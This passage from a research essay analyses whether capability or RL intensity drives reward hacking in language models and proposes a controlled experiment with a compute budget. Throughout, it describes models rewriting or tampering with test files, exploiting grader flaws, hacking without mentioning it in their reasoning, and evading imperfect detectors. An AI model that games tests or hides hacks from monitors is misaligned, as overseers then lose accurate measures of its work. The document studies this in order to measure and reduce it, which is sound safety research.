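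Earlier RL is another form of exposure, and outsiders usually don't know which exploits it rewarded or punished. *From Rebound to Remedy* uses older models to avoid this problem. Llama-3.2-3B came out in September 2024 and Phi-4-mini in February 2025, so their pretraining data and instruction tuning should be fairly comparable.

Even without earlier RL, the models tried to rewrite the test function in many rollouts from the first step of training. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote tests that their own solutions could not pass, so some may have come from an ordinary habit of writing tests rather than an attempt to cheat. Two Qwen3 models that had already had RL, trained the same way as a check, ended with hack rates of 79.0% and 75.2%, close to Llama's 78.9%. Earlier RL therefore did not prevent hacking here, but the final rates don't show whether it changed how soon hacking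 began.

For a study of capability, the safest choice is a model family like Olmo 3, whose developers publish the training data and checkpoints from each stage, so researchers can search the data for hacks. With other models, researchers can at least filter their own fine-tuning data with a strict grader and give every model the same examples.

### Model families differ in how readily they hack

EleutherAI's comparison of Qwen 3 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS separates the ability to hack from the inclination to hack unusually well. The group had first used RL to try to make Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters hack, training them on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Unless the prompt asked for hacks, the models learned them slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed grader's reward and a secure grader's reward grew about a fifth as fast as the reward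 itself, and part of the gap came from ordinary bugs that the flawed grader missed.

The fine-tuning experiment by EleutherAI, mentioned earlier, showed a clearer difference between the families on exploit types that the models had not seen:

| Model | Exploits found when asked to look | Exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

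The two models were equally good at finding exploits, but GPT-OSS used them at least five times as often without being asked. A researcher who studied only these two models might attribute the larger one's lower rate of exploit use to its size.

GPT-OSS models are not consistently more prone to hacking than Olmo models. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, both Olmo models learned to hack after reading about the exploits, while both GPT-OSS models failed to. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) found that GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack reliably from RL alone on a diverse set of programming environments.

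Qwen 3 is just as inconsistent. It hacked readily in the test-rigging environments of Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues. EleutherAI's modified Qwen3-8B went from rare exploits to almost constant hacking within tens of RL steps, but only on problem sets with many of the exploits it already tended to use. How readily a model hacks seems to depend on the combination of its family, earlier training and environment.

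Even the contrast between Olmo and GPT-OSS may not be due to model family. Golechha and colleagues used Olmo checkpoints from before any post-training, but used the finished GPT-OSS models that OpenAI released. OpenAI's post-training could have made them resistant.

To measure an effect of capability, researchers should therefore compare several model sizes within each family, then check whether the trend agrees across families. In a regression, this means giving each family its own baseline, so that only differences within families contribute to the estimate. Even a real trend among Qwen models may not hold for GPT-OSS.

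### Safety training can hide a tendency to hack

Developers look for hacks in their models and train against the ones they find. If they do this more thoroughly for their newest models, the most capable models will have lower hack rates for a reason unrelated to capability. Much of safety training can also be RL, so a measure of RL intensity based on a developer's total RL may combine training that reinforced hacks with training that discouraged them.

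*Countdown-Code* tested a simple penalty that reduced the reward whenever Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered with the files. In the training environment, the hack rate fell below 20%. On HumanEval, the strongest version of the penalty lowered the rate from 38% to 15%, still five times the 3% measured before any fine-tuning. On a harder set of LeetCode problems, it fell from 14% to 3%. The penalty clearly reduced hacking outside the training environment too, but testing in only one of these settings would give a misleading idea of how much of the tendency remained.

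The team also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it may use the loophole and omits this instruction during testing. The models hacked nearly all the time with the instruction and hardly at all without it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the low rate did not mean that training had removed the behaviour. Using a loophole that the prompt offers is arguably not cheating, but the result shows how much a measured hack rate can depend on the prompt's wording.

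Penalising hacks that an AI judge flags has similar limits. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, such a penalty lowered the hack rate from 99.9% to 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 23.6% for Llama. Copies trained without the loophole hacked in only 2.5% and 1.9% of cases when they later had the chance. Wong and colleagues penalised what a realistic detector flagged when training Qwen3-4B, and most runs still ended in hacking.

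Wong and colleagues also found that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Simulated detectors that made random errors did as well as, or better than, real ones of similar or higher accuracy. A real detector's errors follow a pattern, and training can reinforce the hacks it tends to miss. If a researcher then measures hacking with the same detector, the measured rate may fall further than the actual rate.

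The cleanest control uses checkpoints from before safety training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. If only finished models are available, researchers can test them in environments unlike the ones a developer would have trained against, with a detector that was not used in training. A model that has lost the tendency to hack should rarely hack in any of these environments.

### Detectors can favour capable models

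Detector errors matter even without safety training if they are more common for some models than for others. Let $h$ be the true hack rate, $s$ the share of hacks that the detector catches and $f$ the share of honest rollouts that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is:

$$m = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Suppose a weak and a strong model both hack in 20% of rollouts. The weak model's hacks are crude, so the detector catches 95% of them, but it also flags 6% of the model's honest rollouts because they contain strange bugs. For the strong model, the detector catches 60% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest rollouts. The measured rates are 24% and 13%, so the strong model seems to hack about half as often.

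Mistaking weak models' honest errors for hacks is a known problem. In EleutherAI's RL experiments, many of the apparent hacks were honest but faulty code that passed an inadequate grader. The smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, had a high pass rate on the missing-tests exploit mostly because its honest attempts failed on unusual inputs.

There is less evidence that detectors miss more of a capable model's hacks, but one result from Golechha and colleagues suggests they do. When the team combined the invented articles with a prompt that described the exploits, every model learned to hack. Olmo 7B mentioned hacking in its written reasoning about as often as it hacked, whereas Olmo 32B hacked without mentioning it. A detector that relied on written reasoning would have rated the larger model as much more honest. The comparison covers only two models with two runs each, and the team's other experiments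 suggest that training settings also affect what a model's reasoning mentions.

Both kinds of error make capable models look better. They are therefore unlikely to explain a finding that capable models hack more, but a finding that they hack less needs evidence that the detector works equally well on every model. Yao and colleagues' image study needs such evidence because it found less hacking in larger models and used a single AI judge to label the outputs.

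Validation studies seldom establish whether a detector is equally accurate across models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited test files with human review. The AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. But a detector's accuracy is most likely to differ between models in ambiguous cases.

*Countdown-Code* reports how often its judge agreed with people for each checkpoint separately, which is more useful. On HumanEval, agreement ranged from 75% to 96%, but these figures don't measure how many hacks the judge missed. The paper also gives agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), and some of those values are higher than is possible with only two labels. For one checkpoint with 75% raw agreement, it gives a kappa of 0.68, but the maximum with two labels is about 0.53. The annotators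 may have used more than two categories.

Some methods avoid relying on a judge. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, researchers planted exploits, which makes detection equally reliable for every model, but only for the exploits they planted. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) instead removed the loophole and checked whether the result changed. When a mathematics prompt leaked the answer, they swapped in a wrong one, and a model that then failed had been relying on the leak. When the grader had a flaw, they scored the same response again with a sound grader.

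Even these checks can favour capable models, because of how a hack is defined. Wang and colleagues count a response as a hack only if it fails once the loophole is removed, and *Countdown-Code* has a similar rule. A response that tampers with the test but also gives a correct answer is therefore not counted, and a more capable model can produce such responses more often. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting attempts to exploit the grader separately from wrong answers that passed.

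When a study uses an imperfect detector, people can label a random sample of rollouts from each model to estimate $s$ and $f$. The corrected hack rate is then $(m-f)/(s-f)$, which gives 20% for both models in the example. The samples have to be large, because even with 50 confirmed hacks from a model, an estimate that the detector catches 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Thaman's check of 50 unflagged runs covered thirteen models, or about four runs per model, which is far too few to tell whether the detector missed more hacks by some models than by others.

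## What experiment would separate the two causes?

Deng and colleagues trained two sizes of model against a flawed grader, and *Steering RL Training* trained a single size against both a flawed grader and a sound one. Combining the two designs would let researchers vary capability, the amount of RL and the grader independently. They would train at least three sizes of one model family against both graders and test every model at several points during training. A university group could afford this with small models and short runs.

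### Models, tasks and graders

The models should come from one family, with openly documented training and no earlier RL. One candidate is Olmicro, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, released with training code and intermediate checkpoints. Base models have only been pretrained, so no developer has rewarded or punished their hacks. The experiment would use the smallest model, the largest and one in between. Base models follow instructions poorly, so each would first need brief fine-tuning on the same worked examples, with any hacks removed.

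Models this small would fail most LeetCode problems, but they should be able to solve problems from the arithmetic game in *Countdown-Code*, which includes an editable test file. Researchers can generate as many problems as they like, make them harder by using more numbers in each, and check every answer exactly. *Countdown-Code* kept this exact check out of training and used it only to measure hacking.

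The flawed grader would run the test file as the model left it, and the sound grader would run a protected copy. Everything else, including the prompt and the permission to edit files, would be the same. A model trained with the sound grader could still tamper with the test, but doing so would not increase its reward. If the researchers instead took away these models' permission to edit files, the two groups would differ in what they could attempt as well as in what earned a reward.

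Comparing models of different sizes varies capability, but it changes other things too. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and started RL from each checkpoint they saved along the way. Doing the same with the middle Olmicro model would vary skill while keeping the number of parameters fixed. If hacking rose with honest skill both across sizes and across checkpoints, capability would be a credible cause. If it rose only with size, something else about larger models would have to explain it.

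Every run would last 400 steps, each using 16 problems from a set of 1,000, with 16 rollouts per problem. Researchers would test the model after 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, so one run would cover all five RL budgets. The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up, because a falling rate would make the last checkpoints nearly identical.

### What to match, and why one learning rate may be unfair

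Models of all sizes should get the same problems, algorithm, number of rollouts and reward. They should also get the same tuning effort, even if that leads to different settings for each size.

Using the same training settings for every model can make one look much worse at learning than it is. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained several models with one set of recommended settings, then tuned the settings for each model, including the learning rate. Tuning raised Llama-3.1 8B's average across four benchmarks from 58.6% to 73.0%, but raised Qwen-3 14B's only from 81.2% to 82.9%. The gap between the two models shrank from 22.6 points to 9.9. They come from different families, so this isn't a clean comparison of sizes.

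The best learning rate can also differ within a model family. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that it doubled from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to the 3-billion-parameter one. Those experiments used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers instead of RL, so the doubling may not carry over. If something similar holds for RL, a rate that suits the small model would undertrain the large one, and the undertraining could be mistaken for resistance to hacking.

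A fair procedure would be to try the same five learning rates at each model size, in short runs with the sound grader, and pick the rate for each size that gives the best honest performance on held-out problems. Runs with either grader would then use that rate. Tuning with the flawed grader would be a mistake, because the rate that made hacking take over soonest might earn the highest reward. Chen and colleagues save compute by tuning a small model and transferring the settings to a larger one of the same family, but that assumes both sizes work best with similar settings, which is what the tuning is supposed to check.

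If the learning rate is tuned separately for each model size, the models no longer share the same training settings. A few extra runs of the other sizes at the middle model's rate would show whether the conclusions depend on this tuning.

The penalties that keep a model close to its starting point, or keep its answers varied, raise a similar problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that these penalties helped on problems the starting model solved 30–60% of the time but destabilised training on problems it solved at most 6% of the time. The same arithmetic problem could easily fall in the first range for the largest model and the second for the smallest, so the penalties could help one and destabilise the other. For mixed sets of problems, they found training most stable without either penalty, so leaving both out at every model size is probably safest.

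### Making RL budgets comparable

Cheng and colleagues measure an RL budget in rollouts:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

Here $B_p$ is the number of problems per step, $n$ the number of rollouts per problem and $M$ the number of steps. They prefer rollouts to tokens because nobody can reliably predict how long a model's answers will become. The full run proposed here uses 16 × 16 × 400 = 102,400 rollouts. Only $M$ should vary, because raising $n$ would also change how RL discovers hacks and compares them with honest answers.

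Equal compute would be a poor substitute for an equal number of training steps. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more efficiently, but that at the same compute, a model with 32 billion parameters was initially ahead of one with 72 billion. The smaller model could take more steps because each one required less compute.

Even with equal rollouts, one model may be near the limit of what RL can teach it while another has barely started. Khatri and colleagues provide a way to measure this. They found that performance on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

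$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before RL, $R_C$ the rate after budget $C$, and $A$ the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the budget that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Solving for the budget that achieves a fraction $f$ of the gain gives:

$$C = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/B}$$

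Suppose $B$ is 2 for both models, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 40,000 rollouts for the small one and 20,000 for the large one. Reaching 80% of the possible gain then takes twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, so the small model needs 80,000 rollouts and the large one 40,000. At equal progress, the small model has therefore had twice as many chances to find the flaw. The experiment should compare the models both at equal rollouts and at equal progress. If a difference in hacking appeared in only one comparison, it would depend on what "equal RL" means.

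Researchers should fit the curve to the runs with the sound grader, where a higher reward reflects real skill, and treat the fit as approximate. Khatri and colleagues developed the curve for mathematics on much larger models. Even after they excluded the earliest part of training, the ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points across three repeated runs.

### What to measure

Five outcomes answer different causal questions:

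| Outcome | Question |
|---|---|
| Hack rate before RL | Does capability from pretraining lead to hacking without any RL? |
| Onset of hacking | Does capability change how soon RL finds and spreads a hack? |
| Hack rate after a fixed number of rollouts | What is the total effect of capability under this recipe, and of RL at each size? |
| Hack rate at equal honest performance | Does RL against a flawed grader increase hacking beyond what skill explains? |
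| Hack rate on unseen tasks | Did the model learn one trick or a broader tendency to exploit graders? |

Measuring the rate of reward hacking before RL requires a large sample. If 1,000 rollouts contain no hacks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, enough for RL to sample hundreds of hacks during training. Deng and colleagues took 1,024 rollouts per problem in their test-rigging environment before any RL, or about a million in total.

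Defining onset as the first step with a hack rate above one half can also mislead. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the models tried to rewrite tests for about the first 10 steps and mostly failed. They then turned to honest solutions until around step 25, when they began rewriting tests again, this time successfully. A measure that counted attempts could place the onset in those first steps, before hacking had produced much reward. It would be better to count only successful hacks and require the rate to stay above one half for several steps.

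The experiment needs to measure honest performance in a separate test where the model cannot edit the grader, as *From Rebound to Remedy* does. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* instead reports a hack-free win rate, which is the model's win rate in games where it doesn't hack. If a model hacks mainly when it is about to lose, this measure excludes its hardest games and overstates how well it plays honestly.

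Once a model relies on hacking, even a test it cannot hack can understate its capability. After training with the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of LeetCode problems without access to the tests, compared with 15.2% for the copy trained without the loophole. The relative difference was much smaller on HumanEval, where the scores were 57.3% and 68.2%. The first copy probably kept most of its programming skill but stopped using it on problems like those in training. Researchers should therefore match models on their performance without hacking only before hacking begins.

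The cleanest comparison is between two copies of the same model, one trained with each grader. A small model late in training and a large one early in training may also have equal scores, but any difference in how often they reward hack could come from RL or from an effect of size that the scores don't measure.

Unseen tasks should include both new arithmetic problems with the same flaw and different tasks with different flaws, because a model's use of one kind of exploit is a poor predictor of its use of another, as the leaderboard in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* showed.

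### What four accounts predict

| Account | Before RL | With a flawed grader, as RL increases | Flawed against sound grader, at equal skill | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | Larger models hack more | Hacking rises only as far as skill does | No difference | Copies trained with the flawed grader hack more than equally skilled copies trained with the sound one |
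| RL alone | All sizes hack equally little | Hacking rises equally at every size | More hacking with the flawed grader, by the same amount at every size | Sizes still differ after equal RL, measured by rollouts and by distance from the starting model |
| Capability and RL interact | Little hacking at any size | Hacking rises much more in larger models | More hacking with the flawed grader, mainly in larger models | RL raises the log-odds of hacking equally at every size |
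| Honest competence protects | Less hacking on problems the model can solve | Hacking starts later in larger models, or never takes over | More hacking with the flawed grader, mainly in smaller models | Larger models hack as often as smaller ones on problems that only the larger ones can solve |

The comparison of graders in *Steering RL Training* is strong evidence against the view that capability alone explains reward hacking when exploits are easy. It is still unclear whether greater capability strengthens or weakens the effect of a flawed grader, and by how much.

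Models of different sizes may start with different hack rates, so a fair test of the RL-only account compares how much each model's log-odds of hacking change from its own starting point.

The last two accounts can both be right for different problems. Before training, researchers should sort the problems into those that models of every size can sometimes solve, those that only the larger models can, and those that none can. Competence should make larger models less likely than small ones to hack in the second group, because only they can solve those problems honestly. It can't have this effect in the third group, where no model can. *Countdown-Code* gives some support for this, since some models turned to the exploit when their honest performance stopped improving. But others abandoned correct solutions and hacked instead, so being able to solve a problem honestly was evidently not enough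 to prevent hacking.

An easily edited test file may be a weak test of whether capability and reinforcement learning intensity interact, because even the smallest model could find this flaw. The most useful extension would be to add a second flaw that takes some skill to exploit.

### How many training runs are enough?

Suppose one group of models hacks in 5% of rollouts and another in 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent rollouts needed in each group is:

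$$n = \frac{7.85\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.09)}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

Comparing 430 rollouts from one small model with 430 from one large one would only show whether those two trained models differ. Another training run with the same recipe could produce a model with a very different hack rate, and no number of rollouts from the first model would reveal this.

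Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the hack rate between runs of the same recipe, and $m$ the number of test rollouts per run. The number of runs needed in each group is roughly:

$$k = \frac{7.85\left[2\sigma^2 + \dfrac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{m}\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With 1,000 test rollouts per run, and a small correction for having few runs, this gives:

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs needed in each group |
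|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 |
| 2 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 18 |
| 10 points | 65 |
| Every run ends with either no hacking or constant hacking | about 430 |

At a standard deviation of 5 points, increasing the test from 1,000 rollouts to a million would only reduce the number of runs from 18 to 17. In the last row, each run provides a single yes-or-no observation, so the original 430 rollouts become 430 training runs. That case is extreme but plausible, because hacking often either dominates a run or stays rare.

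A small experiment therefore can't distinguish 5% from 10% unless its runs are very consistent. The onset of hacking is a better main outcome because it still varies between runs that all end up hacking constantly. The spread that Deng and colleagues found between groups of five runs implies that the onset in single runs has a standard deviation of roughly 44% of its typical value, assuming a normal distribution and excluding the recipe with the low learning rate. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 7 runs per group to detect a doubling of the onset, 18 to detect a 50% delay, and 57 to detect a 25% delay.

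Two choices would make the runs more informative. First, every model size should train on the same set of random problem orders, so that researchers can compare sizes within each order and remove some of the variation that order causes. Second, if hacking never takes over in a run, researchers should use survival analysis, which would record only that the onset was later than step 400, the final step. This is the standard method in medical trials for patients who are still healthy when the study ends. Recording step 400 as the onset would imply that hacking took over at that step, when it might never have done so.

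### A budget for the experiment

The totals Deng and colleagues report imply that a training step took about 0.06 A100 GPU-hours for their 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.25 for their 4-billion-parameter model. If compute per step follows the same trend for Olmicro, and the middle model has about 1 billion parameters, a 400-step run would take roughly 12, 35 and 75 A100-hours at the three sizes. Eight runs per size with the flawed grader are enough to detect a doubling of the onset. The sound grader needs fewer runs, provided hacking stays near zero.

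| Part of the experiment | Runs | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed grader, 8 runs per size | 24 | 976 |
| Sound grader, 4 runs per size | 12 | 488 |
| Tuning: 5 learning rates per size, 2 runs each, 100 steps | 30 | 305 |
| Smallest and largest models at the middle model's learning rate, flawed grader, 4 runs each | 8 | 348 |
| Middle model from 2 earlier pretraining checkpoints, flawed grader, 8 runs each | 16 | 560 |
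| **Total** | **90** | **2,677** |

Testing the checkpoints might add another 10%, for a total of about 3,000 A100-hours, a third of what Deng and colleagues used for their 325 runs. A group with less compute should drop the last two rows before reducing the number of repeated runs.

A pilot should come first. If the smallest model can't solve any problems after fine-tuning, or the largest solves nearly all of them, the problems need adjusting. The pilot would also show how much results vary between runs. If the variation is twice as large as in Deng and colleagues' experiments, eight runs per size won't be enough.

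### Cheaper sources of evidence

Some open projects now release what a checkpoint study needs:

| Project | Sizes | Released material | Use for this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7 and 32 billion parameters | Data, code, weights and checkpoints, including RL checkpoints | Testing the effect of more RL without training anything |
| Olmicro | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion | Base models, pretraining checkpoints and training code | Starting points for new RL runs |
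| K2 Horizon | Six sizes, up to 375 billion | Weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints | A wider range of sizes, after checking which training stages the checkpoints cover |

Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes four series of RL checkpoints at 7 billion parameters, all starting from the same base model. The four series were trained on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, respectively. Researchers could test every checkpoint in the same hackable environment to see whether the hack rate rises with more RL and whether it depends on the type of training task.

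Another option is to compare Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with Ai2's earlier 32B model. Ai2 produced the later model by resuming the earlier one's RL run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, with additional passes over the same data. The two models differ mainly in the amount of RL, but the later one is also better at mathematics, reasoning and coding, so the comparison would measure the total effect of RL, including any effect through capability. Each model also comes from a single run. If neither hacked much, that could be because Ai2's graders had few flaws to learn from.

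K2 Horizon, from the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM, is the most promising family for repeating the experiment with stronger models because its range of sizes is far wider than Olmo 3's. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that IFM wants outsiders to be able to retrace the models' development and reproduce the results.

Simulation takes even less compute. The ten small runs that Deng and colleagues used to fit their simulator took about 133 A100-hours, less than three runs of their larger model, and each further simulation takes almost no compute. The simulator also ranked recipes by onset better than five real runs of each recipe did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. It would be a good way to choose the problem orders and the length of training before the main runs. But it can't settle the causal question, because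 it assumes that hacks spread in the same way at both sizes. It also can't predict an exploit that only a larger model would find, because it is fitted to hacks in the small runs.

Developers of frontier models could provide the most relevant evidence at little extra cost, because they already save checkpoints and test them. A useful disclosure would list, for each checkpoint:

- the number of RL steps and rollouts so far, and the KL divergence from the starting model
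- the hack rate on a fixed set of hackable tasks, using the same detector throughout
- the success rate on similar tasks with the loopholes closed
- any changes to the training tasks or graders since the previous checkpoint

OpenAI's cooperation in the o3 study shows that such measurements are possible. A company worried about revealing its compute could report each budget as a fraction of the full run's. The figures would be far more informative if they covered two model sizes trained with similar recipes, since a single run can't separate the effect of RL from the effect of the skill it produces. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's choice of tasks and detector.

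### Would the results carry over to frontier training?

Frontier RL runs are much larger than those in the proposed experiment. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model for coding and agent tasks. Its RL run lasted four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and generated more than 100 million rollouts, about a thousand times as many as one run in the experiment would. A hack that appears once in 10 million rollouts would have about a 1% chance of appearing in the smaller run but would almost certainly appear in a run like Beam's.

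Beam's run used nearly a million environments, so each got about 100 rollouts on average, roughly the same as each of the 1,000 problems would get in the small experiment. The main difference is that the larger run has more variety, which gives far more practice to a trick that works in thousands of environments but no more to one that works in a single environment. Because all its problems share one flaw, the small experiment may be a reasonable model of how a general trick spreads, but it is a poor model of how one emerges from many unrelated flaws.

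Richer environments also allow behaviour that an arithmetic game can't produce. When Beam had web access, it began looking for other language models and querying them. Depending on the task, that could be a sensible use of tools or a way to avoid doing the work. Beam's browsing scores also rose during a phase of RL that included no browsing tasks, so some of what large models learn transfers well beyond the training tasks. Small models might transfer much less, in which case the experiment could underestimate hacking on unseen tasks.

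Planted flaws also differ from natural ones because researchers know where they are and leave them in place throughout training. In commercial training, developers patch the flaws they find, so the remaining ones are harder to detect. A more capable model may have a larger advantage over a weaker one in exploiting these than in exploiting a planted flaw such as an editable test file.

Khatri and colleagues successfully predicted the later part of large RL runs from the earlier part, but they used stable training recipes and measured genuine performance in mathematics. They also found that methods that look better at small compute budgets can turn out worse at large ones. Hack rates may be harder to extrapolate because they can jump suddenly, as they did in several of Pan and colleagues' simulations.

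The experiment can partly test whether its results extrapolate to larger models. Before training the largest model, researchers would publish a prediction of its onset and hack rates based on the two smaller sizes. If the prediction failed within this tenfold range of sizes, they would have little reason to trust an extrapolation to a model a hundred times larger. If it succeeded, they would next do a few runs on the Olmo 3 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

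The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size. If honest solutions compete with hacks for reinforcement in small models, they should also do so in large ones, because the RL algorithm treats any two rollouts with the same reward alike. How often a frontier model finds each kind of solution depends on its skill, its tasks and the remaining flaws in its graders, so those rates can only be measured in frontier training.
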